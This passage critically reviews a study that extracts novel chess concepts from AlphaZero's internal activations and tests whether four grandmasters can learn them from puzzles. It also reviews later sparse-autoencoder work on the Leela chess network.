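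More varied positions could also raise the rank. Schut and colleagues reply that the raw inputs have nearly the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human ones. But new combinations of familiar elements may not change the input's rank. Suppose one set of games contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another also contains (1, 1). Both have rank 2. If the network adds a unit that is active only when both inputs are 1, the second set becomes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which has rank 3. A greater variety of piece arrangements could therefore increase the rank in later layers without any new concept. Comparing two collections of human games, say from different decades, would show how large a gap ordinary variety can produce.

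The second filter scores each concept separately. Let $u_1^h, \dots, u_k^h$ be the first $k$ basis directions for the activations from human games, and $u_1^a, \dots, u_k^a$ those for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the error left after rebuilding $v$ as closely as possible from the human directions, and the second is the error left when using AlphaZero's directions instead. For example, let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $k = 1$. If the human direction is $(1, 0)$, the error is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. If AlphaZero's is $(0, 1)$, the error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so the novelty score is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$.

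Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The score may favour concepts from this method whether or not they are new. The vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions might rebuild them better even when they represent a familiar concept such as the bishop pair. Researchers could check this by applying the same method to positions from human games and scoring the resulting vectors. If most of these vectors also counted as new to humans, the filter would be measuring where a vector came from.

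Even a perfect score of this kind would measure what humans play, which is only part of what they know. Grandmasters may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The last test was whether people could learn the concepts. Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in total, and went through three phases:

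1. The player solved about four puzzles per concept. Each puzzle was a prototype, and the task was to find the right continuation.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred.
3. The player solved about four new puzzles for each of the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random. The players never learned which puzzles belonged to the same concept, and they got no verbal explanation of AlphaZero's moves. In the first and third phases, they solved the following numbers of puzzles:

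| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16. The journal article lists 7 of 15 but still reports an improvement of 6 percentage points, which fits only 7 of 16. The difference hardly affects the total.

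For one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In the first phase, the grandmaster had developed a bishop to e3, a natural move towards the centre. AlphaZero played it to g5 first, so that Black would attack it with the pawn move h6, and only then retreated to e3. The extra move matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves the black king exposed, whereas White would be lost if Black had not moved that pawn.

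In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what the two plans have in common. They compared the new vector with those for known concepts and found links to space and recaptures, but these are only hints about its meaning.

### What else could explain the improvement

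Every player improved, but the sample is tiny. Treating the puzzle results as independent gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 40 percentage points for the overall gain of 22 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the results are clustered by player and concept, with four players and 13 concepts. Results for single concepts mean very little, since a player with a 25% chance on each puzzle would solve at least two of four about 26% of the time.

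Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which is too small for these counts. The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, so with eight rises and two falls, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the published figures imply.

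The puzzles in the last phase may also have been easier. With random assignment, any such difference is due to chance, which the wide interval already covers. Random assignment can't remove the effect of order, however, because every player solved the first set before seeing any of AlphaZero's lines and the second set afterwards.

The players may have learned what kind of answer counted as correct. The puzzles came from positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and many of the solutions were quiet, unnatural moves. After studying a dozen such solutions, a grandmaster could do better just by distrusting the obvious move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that top players already look for non-obvious ideas and so are less easily primed. But the second phase showed the players how often the obvious move was wrong in these particular puzzles, which they couldn't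 have known from experience.

Unlike the study of weaker networks, the human study had no control for this. Some grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines from random positions before the final test, which would have served the same purpose as the placebic explanations in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. With only four world-class players, it would be more practical to compare each player's scores across concepts. A grandmaster could study two concepts and then solve new puzzles for those two and for two others. If scores rose equally for all four, the player would have learned something general about AlphaZero's puzzles.

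The grading also complicates the results, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. In these positions, a player who chose the move favoured by a version of AlphaZero only 75 Elo weaker got no credit. Higher scores therefore show that the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero more often, but not necessarily that they played better. Grading each move by how much it worsened the position according to another strong engine would help to distinguish better play from agreement with AlphaZero.

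According to the 2023 version of Schut and colleagues' paper, the players worked under time limits, and a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as incorrect. The scoring rule makes lucky guesses less of a problem, but it requires a grader to judge the reasoning, and knowing which phase an answer comes from may affect that judgment.

The grandmasters called some ideas "clever" and others "not natural". These comments, like the titled players' choices in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, are relevant to plausibility but not to faithfulness.

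Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one. They can't release AlphaZero's code and games, which are proprietary, or the players' individual answers. But they published all the puzzles, so other researchers could repeat the human part of the study with more players and a control group.

### Does AlphaZero reason with the concept?

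If a larger study confirmed that people learn from these puzzles, the concept would be useful, but AlphaZero might still not use it to choose moves. The student network and the grandmasters received positions and AlphaZero's moves, not the vector, so their improvement shows that the positions had something in common that helped to predict those moves.

For example, a vector might respond to positions in which pawns block the centre. Slow manoeuvres behind the pawns are often strong there, so a student who studied some of these positions would do better on others. But AlphaZero might find each manoeuvre by calculating its consequences, while its policy and value heads ignored the vector. The concept would then pass the teachability test even though it played no part in AlphaZero's choice of moves.

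The next step would be to apply the amplification test to the new concepts, on prototypes that were not used to find them. Researchers could also remove the vector's direction from layer 19 and check whether AlphaZero still retreats its queen to c1 instead of capturing on h5. Removing another discovered vector should have less effect on that choice. Since the puzzles' solutions come from the full agent, researchers would have to remove the direction every time the search evaluates a position. Otherwise the experiment would test only the policy's output before search.

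Later work has extended the method to another network but has not repeated the test on grandmasters. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) studied Leela with a sparse autoencoder that receives the starting position's activations together with those of a later position from either the best line or a worse one. Training pushes some features to represent what the two lines share and others to represent how they differ.

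To check the features, Poupart fitted a linear probe that uses them to predict whether an unseen example belongs to the best line. Its $F_1$ was 0.566 with the features meant to capture differences, 0.537 with the shared features and 0.578 with all of them. These scores are low, because always answering "best line" would give an $F_1$ of 0.67 if half of the examples came from the best line. The probe's precision of 0.584 with all features, compared with 0.5 for guessing, suggests that it found a little information. Poupart also interpreted individual features, such as one for a threat by a rook, but calls these examples cherry-picked.

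This is compatible with the AlphaZero results because the two studies used different tests. Poupart's probe had to separate good lines from bad ones in all the test positions at once. Schut and colleagues fitted a new vector to each starting position, then kept only the other positions where it also worked. A vector can succeed on positions chosen this way even if no single vector separates good plans from bad ones across chess as a whole.
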